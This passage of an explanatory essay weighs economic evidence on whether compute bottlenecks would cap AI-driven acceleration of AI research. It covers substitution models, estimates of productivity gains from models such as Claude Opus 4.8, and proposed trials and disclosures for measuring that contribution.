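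Both thresholds assume that labour can partly make up for a lack of compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tests this with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In one version of the paper's model, labour and compute substitute for each other easily, so AI researchers could largely compensate for fixed hardware. In the other, useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, and labour can hardly replace compute. The data don't show which version is right.

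Forethought replies that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more of them on the same computers. They could also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. But Chan and colleagues point out that reducing the compute per experiment doesn't remove the bottleneck if experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. Better algorithms make those runs more efficient too, so the experiments needed to improve the algorithms further grow at the same rate.

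A compute limit could also allow a large speed-up before it stops further acceleration. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a production formula in which labour is only a weak substitute for compute. Under that formula, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Such a limit would rule out endless acceleration but not the tenfold speed-up in Chan and colleagues' example.

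A similar reply applies to the discount for scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute stopped growing, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs. This is plausible, but we can't tell from past data how many such methods exist.

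The Jones law may not hold under full automation. Economists have mostly tested it on growth of a few percent a year. It also puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, although some experiments have to wait for the results of others and training a leading model can take three months or more. Forethought expects developers to use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. For example, they could use a 30-fold gain to train three times as fast and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

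The timing also depends on λ and β separately, but the ratio of two growth rates gives only r. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is hard to believe if researchers sometimes duplicate one another's work. With the same r but a λ of 1, the tenfold speed-up would take 23 months instead of 17. With a λ of 0.7, it would take 32 months, nearly as long as with a false share of 15%.

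AI may also speed up only some parts of research. Cunningham and colleagues describe two necessary processes whose computing requirements add up. If AI reduces one requirement to almost nothing, total efficiency stops improving until someone improves the other process. They also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements quickly, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run brought little further gain. Returns to human labour diminished much more slowly. A model fitted to the agents' early gains would predict far too much acceleration.

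### Measuring AI's contribution directly

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the assumption that a doubling of efficiency doubles research labour. For progress to accelerate without growth in outside inputs, they require

(return to research) × (research effort gained per index point) × (index points gained per unit of log efficiency) > 1.

They put the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They estimate from Epoch AI's data that a one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency adds 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each index point must therefore raise research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

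They estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold rise in productivity from AI. Spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, this is about 9% a point. They consider fourfold an overestimate, so they conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. METR's later finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed is compatible with this conclusion, because the company's staff and computing power were growing too. They also expect the gain per point to rise as models improve.

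The conclusion depends on the efficiency estimate. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the return to research would be about 2.1. The required gain would then fall to 7% per point, so the reported 9% would be enough.

Score inflation matters less to this calculation than to a forecast that compares r with 1. Suppose 30% of the growth in both efficiency and the index is false. The return to research falls from 1 to 0.7, but staff then got their productivity gain from 11 real points of progress instead of 16. The gain per point therefore rises from 9% to 12%, and the two changes cancel out if the figure of 6.5 is right. If only the index is inflated, correcting for it makes acceleration look more likely, because less real progress produced the same gain in productivity.

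Using employee surveys instead of benchmarks doesn't make the calculation reliable, because the survey answers are also open to doubt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore suggest a randomised trial that measures how much more research people do with a more capable model.

They also ask companies to publish the compute used to train models since 2024, and their research spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers. There are no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A forecaster who leaves out such a fast-growing input will overestimate r. A spending breakdown would help correct the input and would show how much weight to give labour relative to compute.

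Ho and Whitfill want more experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress. They would also test whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones, though only a few companies could afford this at the largest scale. Cunningham and colleagues propose two cheaper versions of the budget experiment. Companies could run it with AI agents instead of people, or ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.
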